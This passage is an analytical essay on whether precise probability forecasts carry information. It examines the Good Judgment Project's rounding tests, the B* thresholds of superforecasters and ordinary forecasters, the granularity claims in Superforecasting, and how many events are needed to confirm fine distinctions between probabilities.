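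Superforecasters also lost accuracy when Mellers rounded their forecasts to the nearest value instead of the midpoint. In this earlier analysis, which Mellers and colleagues describe, rounding to the nearest tenth and to the nearest third both made scores significantly worse. Rounding to the nearest tenth leaves a forecast of 0% unchanged, so correct forecasts of 0% can't have caused that loss.

### Does the result depend on extreme forecasts?

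Friedman and colleagues say it does not. To check, they sorted the forecasts into seven segments of the scale and measured the loss in each segment from rounding to seven equal bins. The results are symmetric, because a 97% forecast that something will happen is also a 3% forecast that it won't. The seven segments therefore give four separate results.

| Original forecast | All, Brier | Superforecasters, Brier | All, logarithmic | Superforecasters, logarithmic |
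|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% or 86–100% | 3.4% (−0.5%) | 85.8% (32.2%) | −1.1% (−7.5%) | 70.4% (55.0%) |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | 4.3% (3.7%) | 16.2% (12.1%) | 3.5% (3.7%) | 9.9% (9.4%) |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.3% (2.2%) | 7.0% (4.1%) | 1.6% (1.7%) | 4.4% (3.1%) |
| 43–56% | 1.3% (1.1%) | 1.8% (1.0%) | 0.9% (0.8%) | 1.2% (0.7%) |

Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every part of the scale under Brier scoring. It also made forecasters as a whole less accurate everywhere outside the most extreme segments, under both scores. This supports the researchers' claim that useful precision exists away from 0% and 100%. The losses near 50% are small, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would lose little there. Rounding a calibrated 45% forecast to 50% raises its expected Brier score from 0.2475 to 0.25, which is about 1% worse.

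However, the size of the superforecasters' losses depends heavily on extreme forecasts. Their mean loss is 85.8% in the outermost segments and 1.8% in the middle, and the medians are 32.2% and 1.0%. The 40.4% figure for seven bins therefore comes mostly from rounding forecasts near 0% to 7.1%.

For forecasters as a whole, only the most extreme forecasts showed clear signs that rounding can help. Rounding them improved the Brier score by 0.5% and the logarithmic score by 7.5% on the median question. This suggests that these forecasts were overconfident and that midpoint rounding partly corrected them.

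Friedman and colleagues take this as further support for their claim, since ordinary forecasters' extreme forecasts can't be causing the overall loss if rounding improves them. That is reasonable for the median question, but the mean Brier loss in the same segment was 3.4%, so rounding destroyed information on some questions. The argument also does not apply to superforecasters, whose extreme forecasts lost the most from rounding.

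The 2015 draft gives a different picture of ordinary forecasters' overconfidence because it treats high and low forecasts separately. In the draft, rounding forecasts of 0–14% to seven equal bins made scores on the median question 25% worse. The result probably reversed as much because of the method as because of the additional questions. Everyone who says 3% on a question is right or wrong together, and if most events do not happen, they are right on the median question. The published version groups forecasts of 3% with forecasts of 97%, so one of the two is always wrong, which makes it a better test of overconfidence.

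The draft also shows that, when high and low forecasts were separated, superforecasters' losses from rounding were statistically significant in the four segments up to 56% but not in the three above it. The published statement that superforecasters lose in all seven segments is true of the symmetric results, but in the draft the evidence for useful precision was much stronger for low forecasts than for high ones.

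In the draft, rounding to the official words also improved some forecasts. Between 5% and 20%, it reduced forecasters' error by 20% on average, and superforecasters' by 8%. The largest consistent improvements were in this bin, where rounding moves a 5% forecast up to 12.5%, rather than in the new scale's tighter outer bins, which Friedman and colleagues suggest guard against overconfidence. But between 20% and 45%, rounding made superforecasters' scores about 10% worse.

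### Forecasts close to and far from the event

Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, with a standard deviation of 80 days. Some of these forecasts were very easy. In the last week before a deadline, for example, it may be obvious that a treaty will not be signed in time. Friedman and colleagues call such forecasts "lay-ups", which they define as forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% made within two weeks of a question's closing. There were 109,240 of them, or 12% of the total. The researchers divided the rest into three equal groups by how long before closing they were made, and report that the findings were generally consistent across the groups.

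The draft gives the figures for its smaller set of questions. Its lay-ups include only the forecasts of 5% or less. These are the median losses:

| Forecasts | All, seven equal bins | All, two bins | Superforecasters, seven equal bins | Superforecasters, two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay-ups | 620% | 8,728% | 2,311% | 29,442% |
| Short-term, up to 29 days | 2.6% | 42.0% | 40.7% | 757% |
| Long-term, 83 days or more | 0.7% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 62.7% |

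The losses on lay-ups are so large mostly because the original scores were very close to zero. Superforecasters' median Brier score on these questions was 0.00021, and moving such forecasts to 25% makes the score about 300 times as high. That increase is not evidence of whether the forecaster could distinguish 30% from 35%.

Removing lay-ups reduces the losses but does not eliminate them. For all forecasters, the mean loss falls from 1.8% to 1.4% with seven equal bins and from 29.2% to 21.9% with two. For superforecasters, it falls from 37.7% to 22.3% with seven bins and from 521% to 330% with two, so lay-ups account for roughly two fifths of their measured loss. Some extreme forecasts remain in the data, such as a 2% forecast made three weeks before the deadline, so this is not quite a test without extreme forecasts.

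The draft's figures for the official words are less useful here. They are identical with and without lay-ups, for both groups and for both means and medians, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

Precision became less valuable as the horizon lengthened. Superforecasters' median loss from rounding to seven equal bins was 40.7% on short-term forecasts and 5.6% on long-term ones. For all forecasters, neither the mean nor the median long-term loss from seven equal bins was statistically distinguishable from zero, though the losses from the official words and from cruder scales were. Part of the decline arises because losses are measured as a percentage of the original scores, which are worse for long-term forecasts. Even so, the researchers' finding that precision helps at every horizon holds for superforecasters, and for ordinary forecasters compared with two or three bins,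 but is doubtful for ordinary forecasters compared with seven equal bins, even at a horizon of only a few months.

### Differences between questions

To check whether a few unusual questions had produced the overall result, Friedman and colleagues calculated a precision threshold, B*, for each question. This was the smallest number of bins to which forecasts could be rounded without a median loss statistically greater than zero. Across the 375 questions with enough data, the average threshold was 6.1 bins, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The threshold was above seven for 42% of questions.

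The researchers conclude that seven-term scales reduce accuracy on nearly half the questions. On the other 58%, the threshold was seven bins or fewer. Finer forecasts may still have helped on those questions, since a statistical test can miss a small loss of accuracy, but the benefit of using more than seven bins clearly varied from question to question.

Friedman and colleagues classified the questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics, but neither classification did much to explain the thresholds. This result gives little support to critics who accept precise forecasts about elections but not about wars.

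Agreement and confidence among forecasters mattered more than region or topic. In the draft, the spread of the daily forecasts and the distance of their average from 50% together explained 61% of the variation in thresholds between questions. Adding all the region and topic labels explained only another 4%. Friedman and colleagues interpret the two measures as signs of how difficult a question was. The second measure also connects the thresholds to extreme forecasts, because an average far from 50% means that most forecasters were confident. This is another reason to accept only part of the claim that extreme forecasts do not drive the results.

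### What rounding after the fact can measure

All the participants answered in percentages, and the project did not randomly assign any of them to use words or a coarser scale. The study therefore measures how much information rounding removes from numerical forecasts, not whether asking people for precise numbers makes them better forecasters.

Friedman and colleagues give two reasons for thinking this matters little. First, analysts who follow the official guidelines already have to decide roughly where a judgment falls on the numerical scale before they can choose a word. Second, an experiment with words would be hard to score, because nobody can know whether an analyst who wrote "high confidence" meant 70% or 90%. Researchers could solve the second problem fairly easily by letting one group give any whole percentage, limiting another to seven fixed percentages, and scoring both. That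 would show whether a finer scale leads people to think more carefully or makes them overconfident.

Rounding may also understate what analysts lose when they work in words from the start. The draft gives the example of an analyst who thinks there is a 30% chance that nonlethal aid would enable Ukraine to contain Russian-backed separatists. Slightly encouraging news might raise this to 32%. On a seven-word scale, the analyst would keep the same term and could easily forget the news before the next small piece arrived. Tournament participants could record each small change, so their forecasts still benefit from that record after rounding.

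The test also assumes that readers understand every word as the guidelines define it. That assumption can fail badly, as it did with Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs. The 0.7% loss for the official words therefore comes only from having seven categories, and misunderstandings would add to it. But an intelligent reader may know that analysts who write "almost no chance" usually mean something closer to 1% than to 5%, which would recover some of the information lost to rounding.

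The questions were all about the future, whereas intelligence analysts also judge present facts, such as whether Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad. Friedman and colleagues expect precision to be more useful for such judgments, because the analyst doesn't have to guess how the world will change. They acknowledge that they have no data to show this. They also have no data on questions that take several years to resolve. The decline in the value of precision between one month and three gives some reason to doubt that their results extend that far, but it can't show how quickly that value disappears.

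### Volunteers and professionals

People who volunteer for a forecasting tournament and make at least 25 predictions in a year are probably more interested in probability than most officials. But Friedman and colleagues argue that professionals could match or exceed their results, because analysts collaborate more closely than the online teams did and new US intelligence analysts may train for months rather than an hour. The researchers therefore consider the trained teams a better guide to professional ability than untrained individuals. They also cite the Canadian study, which found that the intelligence forecasts it could score were surprisingly well calibrated.

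Friedman's later evidence is less encouraging. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were "overwhelmingly overconfident" and especially prone to false positives. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that the bias was consistent across civilians and military professionals, and US and non-US citizens. The bias affected judgments about the present as well as the future, which weakens the hope that analysts would judge present facts better than future events.

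These officials appear to have been much worse calibrated than the tournament volunteers, whose confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3% in the study by Moore and colleagues. If officials are often wrong when they say 95% or 100%, rounding their extreme judgments towards the middle could improve them, as it did on the median question for the volunteers. Their distinctions between 30% and 40% could still carry information, since rounding can worsen even a badly calibrated forecaster's score. Their overall level of overconfidence is not enough to establish whether rounding would help them, and *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* does not settle the question.

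Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance and partly reduced their overconfidence. This fits the tournament result that trained teams lost more from rounding than untrained individuals, and suggests an agency worried about overconfidence could train its analysts as well as, or instead of, restricting them to a few words for probability.

### Replications

No independent team appears to have published a full repeat of this test on another tournament as of late 2026. The 2015 draft has very similar results, with mean losses for all forecasters of 29.2%, 10.8% and 1.8% for two, three and seven equal bins, but they come from an earlier set of the same project's forecasts. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues describes the same research. Both sources are useful for checking the calculations and seeing how the results changed as the data grew, but neither gives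 separate evidence that other forecasters would show the same pattern.

The closest thing to an outside check is an informal analysis, *precision of sets of forecasts*, which added random noise to the log-odds of real forecasts to find the point at which the logarithmic score became noticeably worse. Forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, reached that point with less noise than the Good Judgment Project's survey forecasts, which suggests that the Metaculus forecasts contained finer information. Forecasts from the project's own prediction market also reached it with less noise than those from its surveys.

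That test provides little evidence about whether 62% is a better forecast than 60%. The author counted a score as noticeably worse only after it fell by 0.01, a cut-off described in the post as arbitrary. On Metaculus, scores fell that far only when the noise was large enough to move a 50% forecast anywhere between about 35% and 65%. Measured precision also closely tracked the forecasts' original accuracy, so it may mostly reflect which platform had the better forecasts. One commenter asked how the curves would compare with those of perfectly calibrated forecasts, which the post does not test.

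The same post describes a rounding test on Metaculus by the user tenthkrige, who rounded odds instead of percentages. In the chart, Metaculus's own combined prediction seemed to lose accuracy at a finer level of rounding than the community's did. This is some evidence that rounding also reduces accuracy outside the Good Judgment Project. But both predictions combine many people's forecasts, and averaging cancels out some individual errors, so a crowd's forecast may support finer distinctions than any of its members could make alone.

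## Which forecasters gain from precision, and whether a precise number marks a good forecaster

Forecasters differ widely in how much accuracy they lose to rounding, which the average loss doesn't show. One question is which forecasters become less accurate when their forecasts are rounded, since that shows that their extra digits carried information. A separate question is whether habitually using extra digits is a sign of an accurate forecaster. A reader who sees "12%" from a stranger needs an answer to the second question, but most of the Good Judgment Project's evidence is about the first.

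### Whose extra digits carry information

Friedman and colleagues calculated B* for each forecaster as well as for each question. B* is the number of bins below which rounding does detectable harm. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so a seven-step scale was too coarse for most of them. If their B* values followed a bell curve, about a fifth would be below seven.

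The researchers used regressions to find out which forecasters have a high threshold. A regression estimates how much B* changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. The table shows the regression that included every characteristic and covered 1,307 forecasters. For training, teamwork and superforecaster status, the figure is the difference in B* between forecasters who had the characteristic and those who didn't. For the rest, it is the change in B* for an increase of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average forecaster and one who ranks above 84% of the others.

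| Characteristic | Change in B* | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster in any year | +6.01 | yes |
| Better Brier score | +1.74 | yes |
| More questions answered | +1.09 | yes |
| An hour of training | +0.65 | yes |
| Working in a team | +0.52 | yes |
| More revisions per question | +0.41 | no |
| Enjoyment of mental effort | +0.15 | no |
| Numeracy, education, abstract reasoning, reflective thinking, flexible thinking style | −0.04 to +0.04 | no |
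| Granularity (share of forecasts that are not multiples of ten) | −0.06 | no |

The baseline in this regression is 2.9 bins, the predicted threshold for a man with average characteristics who works alone, has no training and never became a superforecaster. Training and a team together raise the predicted threshold to about 4.1 bins, still well short of seven. The baseline in the other regressions is between 3.0 and 3.9 bins.

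A forecaster's threshold depends partly on how many questions they answered, so a threshold of three or four doesn't mean that ordinary forecasters can tell apart only three or four levels of probability. Halving the width of the bins cuts a calibrated forecaster's rounding loss to a quarter but reduces the effect of luck only by about half, so detecting the smaller loss takes roughly four times as many questions. Two equally good forecasters could have quite different thresholds if one answered 50 questions and the other 200.

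Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the effect of answering more questions comes from experience and how much from the larger sample. They argue that the practical lesson is the same either way, because the more forecasts analysts make, the more likely it is that rounding them will consistently lose information. That argument is reasonable for an agency that produces thousands of judgments. But low individual thresholds are partly a result of short records, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary person can do.

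The results for training and teamwork are easier to interpret because the project assigned both at random. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. The regression compares people with the same Brier score, so the 0.65 bins exclude any effect training had through better accuracy. The full effect of training on B* is probably larger.

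The six extra bins for superforecasters are harder to explain. The project chose superforecasters for their scores in the same tournament, so the label carries information about their skill that a single Brier score doesn't. The project also put them together in elite teams, which Mellers and colleagues count among the reasons for its success. The six extra bins therefore reflect talent, effort and help from strong teammates.

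### Numeracy and education

Friedman and colleagues conclude that the ability to make precise forecasts does not depend mainly on mathematical ability, special education or a particular style of thinking. This matters because Sherman Kent, an influential early CIA analyst, divided his profession into "mathematicians" and "poets" according to how comfortable they were with numbers. If only the mathematicians could make meaningful distinctions, the poets would have a good excuse to avoid percentages. In the regressions, adding all six measures of education, ability and thinking style increased the explained share of the variation in B* by only 0.2 percentage points, from about 45%.

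However, these regressions hold forecasting skill constant, and some of the same traits help make people skilful. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a later IARPA-sponsored forecasting tournament. A numerate analyst may therefore gain more from precision than a less numerate one because numerate people tend to forecast better. The regressions show only that numeracy makes no visible difference to that gain between two people who forecast equally well.

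The volunteers were also unusually well educated, and more than half had postgraduate training. *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* (Collins, 2016) reports that the average participant scored higher on intelligence tests than 70% of the population, and the average superforecaster higher than about 80%. The sample included so few people of low ability that the study could easily miss an effect that would appear in a wider population. The study supports the claim that a well-educated "poet" can make useful numerical forecasts, but it doesn't show that anyone can.

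Effort seems to matter more than background. Older forecasters had higher thresholds in the regression that left out effort, training and teamwork, but the difference mostly disappeared when the researchers added those variables. Friedman and colleagues suggest that older participants may have had more time for the tournament.

### Granularity as a sign of accuracy

In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner write that granularity predicts accuracy. According to the passage that Econlib reproduces, the average forecaster who sticks to tens (20%, 30%, 40%) is less accurate than one who uses fives, who is less accurate than one who uses single percentages. Collins called this the most surprising finding in the book. The passage doesn't include the size of these differences.

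The 2018 regressions seem to contradict this. Friedman and colleagues expected people who used finer numbers to lose more from rounding, but granularity made no significant difference to B*. In the regression with the largest sample, 1,821 forecasters, the coefficient was −0.19, nearly significant in the opposite direction. The results were similar when the researchers counted forecasts that were not multiples of five instead of ten.

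Both findings can be true because the book compares the accuracy of people who use different scales, while the regressions compare how much accuracy equally accurate people lose when their forecasts are rounded.

Suppose that 20 of 100 forecasters are skilled, and that 15 of them forecast to the nearest percentage point, as do 20 of the 80 ordinary forecasters. Of those 35 forecasters, 43% are skilled, compared with 8% of the other 65, so forecasting to the nearest percentage point is a sign of skill in this group. Now suppose that rounding to seven bins harms the scores of all the skilled forecasters and none of the ordinary ones, whatever numbers they use. Someone who already knows which forecasters are skilled then learns nothing more about whom rounding harms by checking who forecasts to the nearest percentage point.

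A skilled forecaster who uses only tens can lose a lot from rounding. Midpoint rounding with ten equal bins turns a forecast of 30% into either 25% or 35%, which adds 0.0025 to a calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score. An equally calibrated forecaster who uses all the whole percentages loses only about a third as much on average, because many of those forecasts are already close to a midpoint. This effect of midpoint rounding may have helped to hide any link between granularity and B*.

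The wording of Mellers and colleagues' 2019 chapter makes the two findings even easier to mix up. The chapter calls B* a "granularity index" and reports that accuracy was its strongest predictor. The index measures how coarsely researchers can round someone's forecasts before the loss of accuracy becomes detectable, so this result does not mean that people who enter finer numbers are more accurate. The chapter also concludes that analysts can become more accurate by learning to be more precise. The randomised training partly supports this advice, since it made forecasts more accurate and raised B*, but nothing in the regressions suggests that an analyst would improve by entering 12% instead of 10%.

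### Rounding to the nearest 0.05

The same passage of *Superforecasting* makes the stronger claim that superforecasters lost accuracy even when Barbara Mellers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 0.05, while ordinary forecasters lost little even from rounding to the nearest 0.2. Collins repeats the idea, writing that a superforecaster will distinguish between 63% and 65% and be more accurate as a result. This claim depends on the result at 0.05, because rounding to the nearest 0.05 turns both numbers into 65%.

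The published paper supports a weaker claim. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, rounded forecasts to the nearest 0.05, 0.10 and 0.33. Superforecasters' scores worsened significantly at 0.10, while the two comparison groups' scores did not worsen until 0.33. The paper doesn't mention a significant loss at 0.05, which implies that the test didn't find one. The 2019 chapter leaves out 0.05.

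Tetlock and Gardner may have relied on a separate analysis, since 0.2 is not one of the three scales in the paper. But on the published evidence, rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest 0.1 makes them less accurate, and nobody has shown that rounding to the nearest 0.05 does.

Rounding to the nearest 0.05 may still lose some information. For a calibrated forecaster who uses every whole percentage equally often, rounding to the nearest 0.10 would add about 0.9% to an average score like the superforecasters', and rounding to the nearest 0.05 would add about 0.2%. A study could detect the larger loss and easily miss the smaller one. Superforecasters may well be able to distinguish 63% from 65%, but this test is not evidence that they can.

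### Why people give round numbers

About three quarters of the tournament's forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, but forecasters differed widely in how often they gave finer numbers. Mellers and colleagues report that in the tournament's second year, more than half of the forecasters gave finer numbers in fewer than a tenth of their forecasts. Finer forecasts became more common in later years, perhaps because participants gained experience or because the keenest ones stayed.

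According to Collins, Tetlock's explanation is that evolution gave people little reason to make fine distinctions. Someone who suspects a lion is in the grass needs only "yes", "no" or "maybe". Collins objects that a gene that made people slightly better at deciding when to run would still spread over many generations. Neither offers a test of this.

Research on inflation forecasts provides better evidence. *Rounding Up* (McMahon, Petersen and Rholes, 2026) analysed 17,328 forecasts by 293 people in simulated economies. Participants predicted inflation one and two periods ahead and gave a range around each prediction. They earned more for accurate predictions and for narrow ranges that contained the result. About 48% of their predictions were round numbers, which the researchers defined as multiples of a tenth of a percentage point because inflation in these economies stayed close to zero.

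The researchers varied two things that could make the task harder. Some economies were more volatile than others, and only some participants saw a central bank forecast that they could use as a guide. Greater volatility and the lack of a guide each made people less certain and more likely to round. The lack of a guide mattered more, accounting for 58 to 69% of the rounding that the two factors explained in forecasts one period ahead and 75 to 86% in forecasts two periods ahead.

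This suggests that people often round because they have little idea what a reasonable answer would be, not only because the future is unpredictable. McMahon and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that inflation is usually between 0% and 10% but can't judge whether 2.2% or 3.4% is more plausible, and so may just say 5%. Psychologists call settling for a good enough answer "satisficing".

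People round less with practice. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks the same households about inflation repeatedly, respondents gave round numbers 45% of the time when they were new and 30% of the time after ten months. People who rounded also made larger errors in both the survey and the experiment, even after the researchers adjusted for stated uncertainty. In the survey, their inflation errors were 4.5 to 6 percentage points larger.

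An error gap of that size would not carry over to probability forecasts. Rounding an inflation forecast from 3% to 5% is a large change, and round answers in the survey were usually too high. Rounding a probability to the nearest ten moves it by at most five points, in either direction. But the causes of rounding are probably similar. If people who know less about a question or have less practice are more likely to give round numbers, that would help explain why Tetlock and Gardner found that people who used tens were less accurate. It would also mean that banning round numbers would not make an agency's analysts better informed.

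### One precise number from a stranger

Tetlock and Gardner compared people by the numbers they used over many forecasts. A single 12% from a stranger is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this person does not always use multiples of five. The stranger may have thought carefully, or may have multiplied two round guesses, such as a 30% chance for one step and a 40% chance for the next.

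Some precise numbers come from a good method and reflect little of the forecaster's own ability. Joseph Hertzlinger commented on the Econlib post that averaging other people's estimates is a simple way to become more accurate and also produces finer numbers. Someone who reports a crowd's average of 12% may therefore be passing on a very good forecast without being a good forecaster.

People can also use precise numbers to impress. Econlib introduces the book's claim about granularity as "a deep finding that could easily reverse if widely known", and another reader, John Davies, predicted that bad forecasters would start quoting three decimal places to sound credible. In the invented group of 100 forecasters, 43% of those who used single percentages were skilled. If 40 more of the ordinary forecasters began doing the same, that share would fall to 20%, the same as in the whole group, so using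 single percentages would no longer be a sign of skill.

Scoring does little to discourage this, because changing an honest 10% to 12% barely worsens the expected Brier score. A stranger whose forecasts nobody scores doesn't face even that small penalty.

A track record is much better evidence of skill than a precise number. Himmelstein and colleagues compared ways to identify good forecasters over two tournament seasons of six to eight months each. At first, when forecasters had little or no record, tests of intelligence and other traits helped predict who would do well. As questions resolved, past accuracy became the stronger predictor. Comparisons of accuracy have to allow for timing, because forecasts become easier as the outcome approaches, and someone who always forecasts in the last week will look better than someone who commits early.

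If there is no record, a reader could ask the stranger factual questions with known answers, and how confident they are in each answer. Himmelstein and colleagues describe this approach, known as Cooke's method, as a way to check someone's calibration before any of their forecasts resolve. A reader could also ask what evidence would have moved the forecast to 10% or 15%. A good answer would show that the stranger had considered the difference, though it wouldn't prove that the forecast is accurate.

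None of this is a reason to round the stranger's number. Changing a well-founded 12% to 10% loses a little information, and if 12% is a poor guess, 10% is unlikely to be much better. But without a track record or an explanation, the reader has little reason to trust "12%" more than "about 10%" from the same person.

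## How fine a distinction the evidence can support

In published tests, rounding superforecasters' numbers to the nearest five percentage points, or ordinary forecasters' to the nearest ten, caused no clear loss. But these limits depend heavily on how many questions the forecasters answered, and a larger tournament would probably have revealed losses from rounding to smaller increments.

### Reading the precision threshold

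In their 2015 draft, Friedman and colleagues find a forecaster's B* by rounding all of the person's forecasts to two bins and testing whether the scores get worse. If the loss is statistically clear, they try three bins, then four, and so on. B* is the first number of bins at which the loss is no longer clear. They count a loss as clear if a worsening that consistent would appear less than 5% of the time when rounding made no difference.

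A B* of four means that rounding forecasts to three bins made them detectably less accurate, but rounding to four did not. Rounding to four bins may still lose some accuracy, but too little to distinguish from chance. B* is therefore usually a lower bound on the number of useful bins, which is why Friedman and colleagues call their method "deliberately conservative".

How far B* falls short depends on the number of questions. MacKay shows that luck typically shifts the gap between two forecasters' average Brier scores by less than δ/√*N*, where δ is the typical difference between their forecasts and *N* is the number of questions. The same bound applies to original and rounded forecasts, with δ as the typical change from rounding. If the original forecasts are calibrated, the rounding loss is δ².

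The table applies this reasoning to a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes one forecast per event, with forecasts spread evenly across the scale. It shows how many events are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the loss with a one-sided 5% test on average scores.

| Equal bins | Rounding loss | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 180 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 430 |
| 7 | 0.0017 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 4,900 |
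| 20 | 0.0002 | 20,000 |

In the draft, the average participant answered 93 questions and had a B* of 3.8. With 93 questions, even this perfect forecaster would have only about a 55% chance of showing a clear loss of accuracy when forecasts are rounded into two bins. With all 380 questions in the final data, the chance of showing a clear loss at seven bins would still be only about 25%.

B* can also be low by coincidence. If a forecaster uses only 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, rounding to five equal bins changes nothing because these are the bins' midpoints, so B* can't be higher than five. Rounding to ten equal bins would move every one of these forecasts by five points.

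The lower bound has one important exception. Friedman and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in score by size and compares the ranks of the losses with those of the gains, so a very large gain counts for little more than a moderate one. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 2% chance and six of them happen. Rounding to ten bins changes each forecast to 5%, which produces 94 losses of 0.0021 and six gains of 0.058. The average score improves by 0.0015, but the test indicates a clear loss because the ranks of the losses add up to 4,465 and those of the gains to only 585.

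An overconfident forecaster could therefore get a high B* from digits that made the scores worse. This may help explain why superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins on a few hundred questions, even though the table suggests that ten bins would take thousands. Their good forecasts near 0% and 100% also raised the average, because midpoint rounding moves such forecasts a long way and luck affects the scores of these forecasts less. That average is thus weak evidence that superforecasters can make equally fine distinctions near 50%.

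### Losses too small to detect

Lewis argues that people misread rounding tests when they treat "no significant loss" as "no loss", because a test can miss a small effect.

Nobody can reliably tell a 42% event from a 43% event, but Lewis thinks the distinction can still be informative, with events a forecaster puts at 43% happening slightly more often than those at 42%. Lewis would bet on this pattern among superforecasters at better than 3 to 1. If superforecasters had only a few discrete levels in mind, their calibration would rise in steps, with events at 12% happening 10% of the time and events at 13% happening 15% of the time. They would also be adding more meaningless variation than ordinary forecasters, who use fewer in-between values, and this would be odd because superforecasters have the best scores.

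We can use the tournament results to check roughly whether forecasts stop carrying information below a particular bin width. If they do, the rounding loss should disappear at that width. If forecasters simply make errors of various sizes, the loss should shrink gradually as the bins narrow, roughly in proportion to the square of their width. The table shows each group's mean loss from rounding to three and seven equal bins, as a share of its loss from rounding to two.

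| | Three bins | Seven bins |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the square of the bin width | 44% | 8% |
| All forecasters | 38% | 6% |
| Untrained individuals | 39% | 3% |
| Trained teams | 37% | 7% |
| Superforecasters | 42% | 7% |

The losses shrink at about the expected rate, which favours Lewis's explanation. The main exception is untrained individuals at seven bins, where overconfidence may have offset part of the loss. The check is crude because it uses averages of percentage changes. A group average could also decline smoothly even if each member had only a few discrete levels, as long as those levels differed between members.

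The way forecasts are scored also makes effects easy to miss. Aldous notes that errors in probabilities have only a "second-order effect" on scores. In simulated tournaments of 100 questions, a forecaster with typical errors of 10 points beat one with typical errors of 15 points only 78% of the time. MacKay calculates that if every event has a 50% chance, a forecaster who is always ten points off has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. By the same calculation, detecting a two-point error would take 10,000 questions to reach the clarity that 400 questions give for a ten-point error.

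Lewis's argument has a gap, because an extra digit can be informative and still make the score worse. Suppose events forecast at 10% happen 10% of the time, and events forecast at 12% happen 10.8% of the time. The extra two points are informative, since the second group of events is more likely, but rounding 12% to 10% improves the expected score because 10% is closer to 10.8%.

The last digit of a forecast can therefore carry information and still fail a rounding test. Researchers could test for that information directly by checking whether events happen more often as the last digit rises. For the calibrated forecaster in the first table, this would take about 1,200 events with ten bins, a quarter of the 4,900 that the rounding test needs. If the digits proved informative but exaggerated, as in the example, readers could do better by reading 12% as about 11% than by keeping or rounding it.

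### Whether a gain that small matters

One could reply to Lewis that a gain too small to detect across hundreds of questions is probably too small to affect a decision. Friedman and colleagues accept that a shift of a few percentage points often makes no difference to a single decision. But policymakers face similar decisions many times, and a small shift will matter in some of them. Since nobody can always tell in advance which ones, the researchers advise against discarding the information.

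Suppose a precaution would prevent a $1 million loss that has a 12% chance of happening. The precaution is worth buying at any price below $120,000, but someone who rounds the chance to 10% would pay at most $100,000. Rounding changes the decision only if the price is between those two figures. If prices are spread evenly between zero and $1 million, this happens 2% of the time and costs the buyer $10,000 on average when it does, so rounding costs an average of $200 per decision.

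Someone who makes one such decision will almost certainly never notice the loss, but an agency that makes a thousand would lose about $200,000. Writing "12%" instead of "10%" avoids the loss and takes no more effort.

The reply is more convincing as advice about where to put effort. If the forecast of 12% is six points off, that error costs an average of $1,800 per decision, nine times as much as rounding does. Lewis similarly argues that if a decision changes when 12% becomes 10%, that is a reason to learn more about the probability. If there is no time to do so, the unrounded number is still the better guess, provided the digit is not too exaggerated.

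### How many events it takes to check one distinction

Suppose a forecaster gives each of a set of events a 12% chance, and a critic says the chance is really 10%. The number of resolved events needed to test who is right depends on the error rates researchers will accept. A common choice is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If the critic is right, this test has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring the forecaster, and if the forecaster is right, it has an 80% chance of showing it.

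Let *p*₀ be the critic's frequency, *p*₁ the forecaster's and *n* the number of events. If the critic is right, luck typically moves the observed share by √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*), and the share will exceed *p*₀ by more than 1.645 times that amount only 5% of the time. That point is the cut-off. If the forecaster is right, the share must beat the cut-off 80% of the time, so the cut-off has to lie 0.842 times the typical luck below *p*₁. Putting these two conditions together gives:

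*n* = [1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

For 10% against 12%, the two terms in the square brackets are 0.494 and 0.274. The square of their sum is about 0.588, and dividing that by 0.02² gives roughly 1,500 events.

This formula compares the observed share with a fixed frequency. Testing whether events a forecaster puts at 12% happen more often than events the same person puts at 10% takes about twice as many events in each group, because luck affects both groups.

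| Distinction | Events needed against a fixed frequency | Events needed in each of two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or 70% | 140 | 280 |
| 63% or 65% | 3,600 | 7,100 |
| 42% or 43% | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 10% or 12% | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 1% or 2% | 800 | 1,800 |

A few hundred forecasts are therefore easily enough to settle Lowenthal's question about a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance. Testing Collins's example of a superforecaster who can distinguish 63% from 65% would take thousands. Telling 1% from 2% takes far fewer events than telling 42% from 43%, because the observed share varies less by chance near 0% and 100%. Even so, only about 8 of the 800 events would happen at 1% and 16 at 2%, and the formula is only approximate with such small counts.

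These totals count separate events, not forecasts. The forecasts on the Good Judgment Project's 380 questions were spread across the whole scale. Even if every question had received the same forecast near 42%, the results could not have distinguished frequencies less than about six points apart. The tournament therefore could not have confirmed any one-point distinction in the middle of the scale, however good its forecasters were.

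Researchers need less data to detect an average benefit from precision than to confirm one fine distinction, because they can combine small gains from many parts of the scale. In the earlier example, about 4,900 events would be enough to show that ten bins are too coarse for a calibrated forecaster, while confirming the distinction between 42% and 43% would take 15,000. A forecaster's record can therefore be long enough to show that the finer digits help on average but too short to show that any particular one is right.

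### Adding noise instead of rounding

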